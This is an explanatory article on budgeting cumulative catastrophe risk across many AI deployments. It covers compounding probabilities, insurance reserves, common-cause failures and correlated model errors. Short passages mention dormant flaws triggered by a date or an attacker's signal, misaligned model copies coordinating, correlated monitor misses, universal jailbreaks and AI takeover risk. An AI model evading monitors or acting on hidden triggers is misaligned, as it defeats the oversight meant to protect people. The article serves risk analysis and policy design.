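# Cumulative catastrophe risk across many AI deployments, and how to budget it

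## What does it mean to budget catastrophe risk across AI deployments?

A risk budget for artificial intelligence is an explicit upper limit on the chance that AI systems, taken together, cause at least one catastrophe over a stated period. A company or regulator could set the limit and then divide it among those who create the risk. One reason to have a budget is that small risks add up. Suppose an AI system used by one company has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an event that kills more than 50 people. Hardly anyone would reject the system over that risk. But if a million companies each use such a system, the expected number of these events is one a year, even though each company's own risk is still one in a million. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one event within the year is about 63 percent.

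These inputs are illustrative. There is no agreed figure for the catastrophe risk of an AI system in use, and the risk presumably differs enormously between a shoe shop's chatbot and an agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) that can operate a power grid. Whatever the exact figure, someone who approves systems one at a time, each against its own threshold, never checks their combined risk.

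A *deployment* is one AI system used in one setting, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. A *release* is a new model that a developer makes available to users. One release can be used in many thousands of deployments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, says that three providers' models underlie more than 80 percent of deployments.

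### Where the line for "catastrophe" lies

A catastrophe is an event that causes mass deaths or very large damage. Definitions differ on how many deaths or how much damage is required.

California has a legal definition in SB 53, a law on the most heavily trained AI models that the state enacted on 29 September 2025. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type. The model has to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack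 or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. (The law's verb "deploy" means making a model available to third parties, which is a release in the vocabulary above.)

The test counts only harm from a single incident, so a model that contributed to one death in each of 500 unrelated incidents would never meet it. The threshold of 50 people came from drafting more than from any theory. It was more than 100 in a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft, and 50 in a later Assembly analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The billion-dollar threshold did not change.

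Insurers set a lower threshold and measure it in money. Trout and colleagues explain that insurers call a risk catastrophic when losses would be around hundreds of millions of dollars or more, the size at which private cover becomes scarce or very expensive. They reserve a separate term, "societal-scale risk", for scenarios above roughly $50 billion, which they consider almost uninsurable in conventional private markets, and they note that AI policy people often use "catastrophic" for this larger class. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, uses a more severe definition, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The most severe definition is human extinction.

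These definitions measure different things, so they don't form a single scale of severity. A software failure that costs $600 million and hurts nobody is a catastrophe to an insurer but doesn't meet California's threshold. A small chemical attack that injures 60 people may meet that threshold but cost too little for an insurer to call it catastrophic. Humans could permanently lose control of AI on a day when nobody dies. The death of everyone alive would harm more than a hundred million times as many people as an event with 51 serious injuries, so "a 1 percent chance of catastrophe" might describe a tolerable industrial hazard or an intolerable one.

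### Risk per what?

The second step is to choose a unit of *exposure*, such as deployments, hours or actions, for counting the opportunities for failure. Road safety has a good one in the vehicle-mile, which allows deaths to be reported per mile driven. Trout and colleagues looked for an AI equivalent but could not compute an absolute rate, because the public records of incidents and of usage measure fundamentally different phenomena. They instead asked whether incidents and usage had grown at similar speeds since 2023.

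Converting between units requires a count, which is easy to get wrong. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the AI chips produced over two years could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The underlying estimate, from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, is 33 to 171 million such agents at once with the most capable models. Because a session runs through nights and weekends, Li and Bye also express the same capacity as the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Multiplying a one-in-a-million risk "per agent" by the second range instead of the first roughly quadruples the total, even though the computing capacity is the same.

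The choice between a per-action limit and a yearly limit also matters as usage grows. For a deployment that performs 10,000 actions a day, a yearly risk of one in a million is about one in 3.7 trillion per action. If traffic doubles, a per-action limit allows the yearly risk to double too, while a yearly limit requires the operator to halve the risk of each action. Neither limit is wrong, but only the yearly one keeps the total risk steady, and only while the number of deployments stays the same.

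Per-query figures can mislead in a further way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* separates several quantities that all sound like "the risk" of a bad output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the chance that a given query draws out the behaviour. The worst-query risk is the highest such chance among the queries in a sample. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose chance exceeds some threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one bad output appears when the model answers every query once. Suppose each of a million queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing out the behaviour. The worst query then looks safe, and the share of queries above a threshold of 1 in 1,000 is zero. The aggregate risk is above 99.9 percent. (A bad output is of course a long way from a catastrophe. Most would do little harm.)

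Some danger does not accumulate with use. Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, which builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, from *step hazard*, which comes with each advance to a stronger model whose properties are not yet known. If developers slow down, they spread the same advance over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. So a regulator who counts risk per month and one who counts it per release can disagree about whether the same slowdown helped, even if both calculate correctly.

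A risk budget can also be set per company. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has floated a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. This cap can be treated as a *hazard rate*, meaning the chance of catastrophe per unit of exposure given that none has happened yet. Gan calculates that one company at the cap would carry a risk of about 11 percent over a year. If hazards simply add across companies, four companies at the cap all year would carry about 38 percent between them.

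*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary risk management process, in which an organisation settles the scope, the system's boundaries and the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk. This order matters because a probability quoted before those are settled can be made to look large or small at will. The paper finds that stable scientific consensus is notably lacking for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

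### How many, how likely, how bad

Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. With many deployments, probability becomes two separate quantities, the expected number of catastrophes and the chance of at least one. For example, 1,000 deployments might each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a $1 billion loss. Their failures could be independent, or all the deployments could share one flaw, so that either none fails or all do.

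| Per year | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | about 63% | 0.1% |
| Loss, if any occurs | nearly always $1–3 billion | $1 trillion |
| Average loss | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The two columns are equivalent on average. A regulator who limits the chance of at least one failure will much prefer the column with the shared flaw, which seems perverse because that column includes the possible trillion-dollar loss. The regulator can avoid this by limiting the chance of losses above a given size. The chance of losing more than $50 billion in a year is 0.1 percent with the shared flaw and almost zero without it, so a limit at that threshold favors the column without the flaw. One probability limit is therefore unlikely to be enough for every kind of harm. A sensible scheme would have a looser limit for billion-dollar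 events and a far stricter one for events that threaten a whole society. For extinction, the first two rows are the same because it can happen only once.

### How insurance handles loss

Insurers have worked for centuries on how to survive many uncertain losses, and their vocabulary is useful in other fields. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1-in-100 chance per year of losing $10 million, should expect ten losses a year, totaling $100 million.

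The *premium* is the price each firm pays upfront. If it is, say, $130,000, the insurer collects $130 million. The insurer uses this money to build its *reserve*, which covers the claims it expects to pay, including those for losses that have happened but haven't been reported yet. It also holds *capital* for years that are worse than expected. Trout and colleagues give the usual regulatory standard as a loss that comes once in 200 years. This pool has nineteen losses or fewer in at least 199 years out of 200, so $190 million is enough. Ignoring the insurer's running costs, $60 million of capital fills the gap between premiums and claims. The mathematics of insurer bankruptcy generally treats all this money as a single sum, called the reserve.

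Insurers also limit their own losses in two ways. A *policy limit* is the most an insurer will pay under one policy, typically over a year. The policyholder pays any losses above the limit, and if the policyholder goes bankrupt, the victims are not compensated for those losses. *Reinsurance* is insurance that an insurer buys from other insurers to pass on part of a risk too large to bear alone.

All of this assumes the losses are mostly independent. If one event struck all 1,000 firms, the claims would total $10 billion, with only $190 million available to pay them. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it is an obvious worry for AI because three providers are behind most deployments.

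### Losses that money can repair

Insurance spreads losses across years and policyholders. This almost fully remedies a loss like a burnt warehouse or a corrupted database, because the owner can rebuild and the insurer can raise its prices and stay in business. The insurer can set premiums close to the average loss because, over enough years and policyholders, the amount it pays out per policy will be close to that average.

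A loss is unrecoverable if it ends the activity or kills its victims. Whether a loss is unrecoverable depends partly on who bears it. A $5 billion liability would bankrupt a company worth $1 billion, but the national economy could absorb it. A death is unrecoverable for the person who dies, even if the family is compensated. Some losses start out repairable and then spread. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Insurers did this with terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when construction froze and aircraft stayed on the ground. A payout for the direct damage would leave most of the lost output uncompensated.

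Extinction is the extreme case, because it leaves nobody to file or pay a claim and no later years over which to spread the cost. The permanent loss of control that Gan describes is similar even if people survive it, since by definition no payment could restore their control. No premium could be a reasonable price for such a loss in the way that $130,000 was above, so the only option is to limit its probability beforehand.

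Insurance methods were built for losses that can be repaired, so it would be a mistake to apply all of them to catastrophes, but one part transfers fairly well. Actuaries have long studied a loss that is final for the insurer, its own bankruptcy, and they ask how likely it is ever to happen over many risky years. A risk budget has to answer much the same question for a society, which is how likely it is ever to suffer a catastrophe it can't recover from.

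### What a budget would limit

AI use already far exceeds the million deployments in the opening example, at least if we count people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each user had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with the system's help, the expected number would be 1.2 catastrophes a year from one company's products.

A risk budget caps the *cumulative probability*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a stated exposure and period. It has to specify what counts as a catastrophe, whose deployments are included, how long the period lasts, and the limit itself. For example, a budget could allow all AI deployments in a country, taken together, at most a 1-in-10,000 chance over ten years of causing an event that kills more than 50 people. Split evenly over a million deployments, that limit allows each one a risk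 of 1 in 100 billion per year, which is 100,000 times lower than the one-in-a-million risk that looked negligible at the start.

A budget differs from a cap on the rate of risk. The 1 percent monthly cap in Gan's account is meant for a short period, a rapid climb in AI capability that the AI Futures Project thinks would take 18 months at full speed. If the same cap stayed in force for ten years and a company was always at the limit, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would reach about 70 percent without a single breach. Under a budget, risk that a developer has already run counts against the total even if nothing went wrong, so a developer who uses most of the budget early must then run fewer systems or safer ones.

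*CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for tracking an AI system's risk as it runs, uses "risk budget" more narrowly to mean the maximum allowable risk of that one system, divided among its data, hardware and models. Two cautions in that work also apply to a budget shared among companies. The total can stay within its limit while one part exceeds its share, because another part uses less than its share. The risks of the parts also may not add up to the risk of the whole. For example, two companies' trading agents could each be safe alone but dangerous in the same market, and neither company's share would include that danger.

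## How fast do small risks add up?

Suppose that n deployments each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe this year, and that they fail independently. One deployment gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Two both get through with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

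When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is very close to exp(−np), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −np. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 1 − exp(−np). For 10,000 deployments with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, np is 1, and the exact and approximate formulas both give 63.2 percent. The opening example of a million companies gives the same figure because np is 1 there too.

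If the deployments have different risks, the sum of their risks replaces np. One deployment with a 1 percent risk adds as much to the sum as 10,000 deployments with a risk of one in a million each. A regulator who checks thousands of harmless chatbots but misses one dangerous system has therefore missed most of the total risk.

A regulator can also start from a limit on the total risk and work backwards. To keep the total under 1 percent, np must stay below −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005. With 10,000 deployments, each one can then have a risk of about 1 in a million, a hundred times lower than before. Halving each risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 only brings the total down from 63 to 39 percent. When the sum of the risks is below about 0.1, the total is nearly equal to the sum, so addition is good enough. By a rule called the *union bound*, the chance of at least one failure is never more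 than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures aren't independent, so addition never understates the total.

Risk accumulates over years as it does over deployments. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled a world in which E people or groups each have a yearly chance P of ending civilization. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For 10,000 deployments, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the median is about eight months. As a stand-in for the number of people who might one day be able to misuse a genetic technique, Sotos counted about 180,000 authors with at least five papers on such techniques over eight years. If each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilization, the median survival time would be less than four years.

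### When the risk changes over time

Real risks rise and fall, so the general formula sums the hazard rate over the whole period. If that sum is H, the cumulative probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), regardless of the order of the hazards. Gan uses the formula in reverse to convert a 75 percent chance of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.386. The risk from each new release adds a one-time amount to H. Ten releases that each carry a 0.1 percent risk add about 0.01, as much as one year at 1 percent.

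If the hazard stays constant, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks toward zero. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent after 10 years, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 460.

If the hazard halves every year, the hazards for all future years add up to the first year's hazard times 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which is never more than twice the first year's hazard. An industry that starts at 1 percent a year then has at most a 2 percent chance of ever causing a catastrophe. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) uses the term "years at risk" for the number of years at the initial hazard that would add up to the same total hazard as the entire future. If each year's hazard is a fraction b of the previous year's, the years at risk are 1/(1 − b). That is two years if the hazard halves every year, ten if it falls by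 10 percent a year, and a hundred if it falls by 1 percent a year.

The total can stay finite even if the hazard doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year. If the hazard is c/n² in year n, for example, the total is about 1.64c. But the total can also grow without limit even though the hazard approaches zero. This happens if the hazard is c/n, and catastrophe is then certain in the long run. With c at 1 percent, however, the chance of catastrophe would take roughly 10^30 years to pass 50 percent. So we can't judge from an unbounded total whether anyone now alive should worry.

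The total also grows without limit if a small part of the risk stays constant while the rest falls. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second and so on, and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in a year, the data have a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, because they are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. Any fixed yearly chance of an event that destroys every drive at once, such as a comet strike, reduces that chance to zero. For AI, the constant part might be a kind of accident that safety work can't make rarer.

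### When the number of deployments grows

If the number of deployments doubles every year and each deployment's risk stays constant, the total annual hazard doubles too. If each deployment's risk instead halves every year, the annual hazard stays constant, which still makes catastrophe certain in the long run. For the hazard summed over all years to stay finite, the risk per deployment must more than halve every year.

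The table below shows the cumulative probability of catastrophe by the end of each year. It starts with 10,000 deployments, each with a one-in-a-million risk, for a combined hazard of 1 percent in the first year.

| Number of deployments | Risk of each deployment | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | Certain |
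| Constant | Halves yearly | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Doubles yearly | Constant | 1.0% | 6.8% | 27% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| Doubles yearly | Falls 40% yearly | 1.0% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 23% | Certain |
| Doubles yearly | Halves yearly | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | Certain |
| Doubles yearly | Falls 60% yearly | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

The fourth row is the most likely to mislead people. By the tenth year, each deployment is about 99 times safer than in the first, but there are 512 times as many deployments, so the yearly hazard is about five times as high.

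Even slow growth in the number of dangerous actors matters over long periods. Sotos calculates that growth of 1 percent a year would cut a median survival time of 600 years to about 190. By the same formula, doubling the number every year would cut it to less than nine years. Sotos warns that unbounded exponential growth soon becomes absurd, so calculations like this only make sense over short periods.

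Growth doesn't have to be exponential to turn a finite lifetime hazard into an infinite one. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an example in which the hazard is a technology level multiplied by a safety factor that falls as one over the square of time. The lifetime hazard is then finite if technology grows more slowly than linearly, and infinite if it grows faster.

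How fast AI exposure is growing depends on the unit used to measure it. In its 2025 *Q3 earnings call*, Google reported processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month, more than 20 times as many as a year earlier. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, the figure later passed 3.2 quadrillion. If risk rose in proportion to tokens, twentyfold annual growth would mean that the risk per token had to fall by 95 percent a year to keep total risk constant. But the technology site The Decoder points out that tokens mainly measure computing effort, which is growing faster than actual use. A model that writes ten times as much hidden reasoning before answering the same question presumably isn't ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

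### Should repeated risks of ruin count as inevitable?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that society should never take a repeated risk of total ruin, meaning an unrecoverable loss, like that of a gambler who has lost everything. They imagine someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off, survives, and is offered another. If the first risk was reasonable, so is the second, and so is each one after that. But as the number of exposures grows, the probability of ruin approaches 1, even at one in ten thousand each time. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

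A separate argument is based on treating the cost of permanent harm as infinite. That cost is still infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so no finite benefit could outweigh it. On this view, cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply.

Taleb and colleagues limit both arguments to harm that is global and irreversible. They would allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident stays local, but not for genetically modified crops, which they believe could spread uncontrollably. By that test, an AI failure that killed 60 people would call for ordinary risk management, and a real possibility of extinction would call for prohibition.

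The inevitability argument holds only if the activity never stops and the hazard doesn't fall fast enough to keep the total bounded. Hellman's Cold War essay *Nuclear War* makes a similar argument about nuclear deterrence and is clearer about how to escape it. Hellman compares each false alert and each small war to pulling the trigger in Russian roulette. A revolver with 600 chambers takes longer to kill a daily player than one with six, but the player will still die eventually unless they stop. Stopping can be difficult. Hellman thinks even scrapping every nuclear weapon wouldn't be enough, because people would still know how to build them. AI poses a similar problem because a developer can shut down a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

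The hazard might also fall while the activity continues. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* argues that nuclear war is unlike a coin flip because people can reduce its yearly chance, and that a limited accident may lead them to take precautions against a larger war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as a society grows richer, it has more to lose and gives up less by spending on safety. Under good policy, the hazard can therefore rise for a while and then fall quickly enough for long-term survival to be possible. Good policy is a large assumption, though, for an industry in a race.

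Evidence that the hazard from AI is falling can be misleading. The closest data are about ordinary failures within a task, such as a coding agent getting stuck. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that the data fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve.

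Regulators could make the same mistake with deployments. Suppose that 1,000 systems each have a 20 percent chance of a serious failure per year, another 1,000 each have a 1 percent chance, and operators retire every system that fails. The average failure rate drops from 10.5 percent in the first year to about 3 percent in the eleventh, although no system has become safer. If a regulator took the drop as a sign of progress and approved 2,000 new systems in the same mix, the new systems' failure rate would start at 10.5 percent again.

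Even if the inevitability argument succeeds, it doesn't show how much sooner AI would bring about extinction, which is what matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes give humanity a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 870,000. Any constant yearly risk above zero makes extinction certain eventually, with or without AI, so "inevitable" could mean within a decade or in half a million years. The infinite-cost argument has a similar weakness. If every nonzero risk of ruin is infinitely bad, then a 10 percent risk is no worse than a one-in-a-trillion risk, and there is no reason to prefer the safer policy. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, but someone still has to decide how small those risks must be, and a risk budget is one way to do that.

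Their point about one-off risks still holds. Someone who approves a risk of ruin because it is small has in effect approved every later risk of the same size, so they should judge the combined risk of the whole series.

### A yearly limit and a lifetime limit

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it makes no sense without a stated period. Limits on AI risk also need a stated period. A limit of 1 percent per year is much looser than a limit of 1 percent over the whole life of an industry. An industry that is always at the yearly limit has a 39 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years, and it would use up the lifetime limit in its first year.

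Under the lifetime limit, the industry must either keep reducing its total hazard or eventually stop operating. It could operate indefinitely by starting at half a percent in the first year and halving the hazard every year after that. If the number of deployments also doubled every year, the risk of each one would have to fall by 75 percent a year. A yearly limit requires no improvement in safety as long as the number of deployments stays the same. A regulator could still enforce the lifetime limit through yearly limits that tighten on a schedule adding up to the right total.

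Proposals can state both a total risk and a monthly risk without making clear how long the period lasts. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* converts an illustrative total of about 40 percent risk of AI takeover into an average of roughly 1 percent per month for each of three companies. Those figures agree if the dangerous period lasts about 17 months, which is roughly how long it would last at full speed. But the policy is meant to slow development down. If the period stretched to 30 months, the same monthly average would add up to a total of 59 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly average of less than 0.6 percent per company.

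## What changes when many deployments can fail together?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that deployments fail independently, but a *common cause*, such as a flaw in a model they all run on, can make many of them fail together.

This example again compares an independent version and a shared-flaw version of 1,000 deployments, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure this year. In the shared-flaw version, there is a 1 percent chance that the model behind all 1,000 has a hidden flaw. If it does, each deployment fails with probability 10 percent, rather than with certainty as before. If it doesn't, none fails. Each deployment's risk is still 1 in 1,000 (10 percent of 1 percent), so someone who knew only that figure could not tell which version they were in.

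| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 or more | Practically zero | About 0.5% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 100 |

Sharing a model cuts the chance of at least one failure from 63 percent to about 1 percent, but when failures do happen, about 100 deployments fail together.

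Which version is worse depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe, defined here as more than 50 deaths. If one failure can kill that many people, as when an agent helps someone release a pathogen, the independent version is far worse. If each failure kills one person, the independent version practically never reaches 51 deaths, while the shared flaw has a 1 percent chance of doing so. (A hundred deaths at a hundred companies might not count as a "single incident" under California's law, even if one flaw caused them all.) Each failure can also do more harm when others happen at the same time. A hospital whose AI system fails can send patients to other hospitals, unless their systems have failed too.

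Extinction might take only one failure, in which case a shared model looks safer on these numbers, provided that sharing doesn't change each deployment's own risk. But it might raise that risk. For instance, copies of one misaligned model could pursue the same goal together and achieve what none of them could alone.

The risk from shared flaws also adds up differently over time. A flaw that is in the model from the start is a one-time risk of the release, so ten releases with separate 1 percent risks have a combined risk of 9.6 percent. In the version with independent failures, the combined risk over ten years is 99.995 percent. A first year without failures would practically rule out a flaw that was active from the start, because 1,000 flawed deployments would almost never all get through a year. It would be no evidence against a flaw that stays dormant until a certain date or an attacker's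 signal.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

The union bound holds no matter how the failures are related, and so does a lower limit on the total:

largest single chance ≤ chance of at least one failure ≤ sum of the separate chances

The chance of at least one failure can't be smaller than the riskiest deployment's own chance of failing. It can't exceed the sum of all the deployments' chances, because the sum counts every outcome with a failure at least once and those with several failures more than once. In the example, the total would be at its lower limit of 0.1 percent if all the deployments always failed together. It would be at its upper limit of 100 percent if exactly one failed every year, so independence, at 63 percent, isn't the worst case.

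A range from 0.1 to 100 percent is useless as a forecast, but a regulator can set a budget using only the upper limit. Suppose the regulator wants at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of any failure among 1,000 deployments, and allows each one a risk of 1 in 10 million. The total risk then can't exceed 1 in 10,000, whatever flaws the deployments share, so nobody has to estimate a correlation. If the failures are independent, the total is within 0.01 percent of the limit, and the rule is barely stricter than necessary. If the deployments all fail together or not at all, the total is 1 in 10 million, and the rule is a thousand times stricter than necessary.

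A similar rule covers catastrophes that require many failures. By Markov's inequality, the chance of k or more failures is at most the expected number of failures divided by k. When the expected number is one, the chance of 100 or more failures is at most 1 percent, and with the shared flaw it is about half that. A regulator could lower the limit to 1 in 10,000 by holding the expected number of failures to 0.01, again without knowing how the failures are related.

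These rules work only if each deployment's risk estimate includes the risk from the shared model. A bank that tests its own software but assumes the underlying model is sound would leave out the entire 1 in 1,000 risk in the shared-flaw version.

The bounds are also much less helpful when the parts are unreliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers tasks that succeed only if every agent in a chain succeeds. If four agents each succeed 75 percent of the time, their chances of failure add up to 100 percent, so the guaranteed success rate of the chain is zero. Measuring how often agents fail together narrows the range. With more such measurements, the guaranteed success rate of one four-stage system rose from about 25 to 41 percent.

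The guarantee is weaker still for safeguards. Suppose a dangerous action gets through only if two monitors both miss it, and each misses 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets through. Without that assumption, we can guarantee only that at most 1 in 1,000 gets through, which is the same guarantee one monitor gives.

### How engineers model common causes

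Nuclear plants have the same problem with backup equipment. If a cooling pump fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed, two independent pumps should both fail 1 time in a million. But a flood, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance mistake can disable both. Nuclear engineers allow for this with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. With a beta factor of 10 percent, both pumps fail about 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. A third pump would hardly help, since the common cause would disable it too.

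*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that check other AI systems' work. In this setting, the beta factor is the share of a reviewer's misses that come from something it shares with the system under review, such as the underlying model. Even if the two shared nothing, their misses wouldn't be independent, because some cases are hard for any reviewer.

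The beta factor treats a common cause as all or nothing. The alpha-factor model, described in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), is more flexible because it records what fraction of failures involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. These fractions are hard to estimate because engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together. For AI, even data on individual failures is scarce. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models faults in shared AI models mathematically, but it uses illustrative numbers throughout and treats estimating the actual values from real deployments as an unsolved problem.

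The shared-flaw example is a *mixture model* with two possible states of the world, flawed and sound, and failures are independent within each state. The overall chance of at least one failure is the average of the chances in the two states, weighted by how likely each state is. If each deployment of a sound model also had a 1-in-100,000 risk, the sound state would add about 1 percentage point, bringing the overall chance to about 2 percent.

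Mixture models can also show how much diversification would help. Suppose the 1,000 deployments are split evenly among three providers' models, each with its own independent 1 percent chance of a flaw. The chance of at least one failure triples to 3 percent, but a single flaw now causes about 33 failures instead of 100. The chance of 100 or more failures falls from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2 million. If a tenth of each model's flaw risk is common to all three models (a beta factor of 10 percent), that chance rises to about 1 in 2,000. By this measure, using three providers is then ten times safer than using one, rather than ten thousand times safer. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how often different companies' models share a flaw.

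Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of large numbers. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for this. If N agents' errors each have variance σ² (a measure of spread) and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding deployments shrinks the term divided by N but does not change ρσ². In the shared-flaw example, the correlation between any two deployments' failures is only about 0.1, yet the 1,000 deployments spread risk no better than ten independent ones would.

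### What AI deployments have in common

Trout and colleagues list model providers as one of six sources of accumulation risk. They name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three providers behind most deployments. Their figure for the combined share is best treated as rough, because they also list it among the figures that nobody tracks systematically.

| Source | How it affects many deployments | Example |
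|---|---|---|
| Model providers | A flaw in a model reaches every application built on it | In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later |
| Cloud companies | Agents run in the same data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud capacity |
| Application developers and tools | One bug reaches all of a developer's customers | A vulnerability in Salesforce's agents could have leaked customer data |
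| Weaknesses in the technology itself | One attack works against many companies' models | Universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat many models' safeguards |
| Interactions between agents | One agent's behaviour changes that of others | Bing Chat in 2023 read users' posts of its "evil" replies, which made more such replies likely |
| Changes in the law | One ruling makes many companies liable | Unexpected legal changes helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |

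An insurer has to worry about all six, but some matter more than others to someone budgeting for deaths. A court ruling raises the cost of harm without injuring anybody. A cloud outage mostly stops agents from acting, which is dangerous where people depend on them and inconvenient elsewhere. Flawed models, universal weaknesses and bad interactions are more worrying because they could make many agents cause harm while still running. Trout and colleagues note that attacks on universal weaknesses have so far been demonstrations and that strange behaviour among groups of agents hasn't caused catastrophic losses. They also point out that one release can give agents everywhere a dangerous new ability, so a common cause needn't be a flaw.

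Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study in November 2026 on how companies' AI systems can fail together. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains the study's distinction between concentration, where companies depend on a common provider or model, and correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways without any common provider. For example, two firms might buy from different software suppliers without realising that both rent the same model, or they might use different models that learned the same mistake from similar data. The evidence is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) notes that the study doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study supports the claim that common causes exist, but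 it can't be used to estimate a beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes dependence on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Some insurers already exclude losses from large outages at model providers.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model do fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. The handoff could explain some of this, since a mistake by the first agent can ruin the second agent's work. But giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, so the shared model was responsible for at least part of it. Choosing a model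 from another company made no further detectable difference.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent, but even models with unrelated errors would match more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

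Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any competent employer would reject, so shared error doesn't explain the whole 20 percent.

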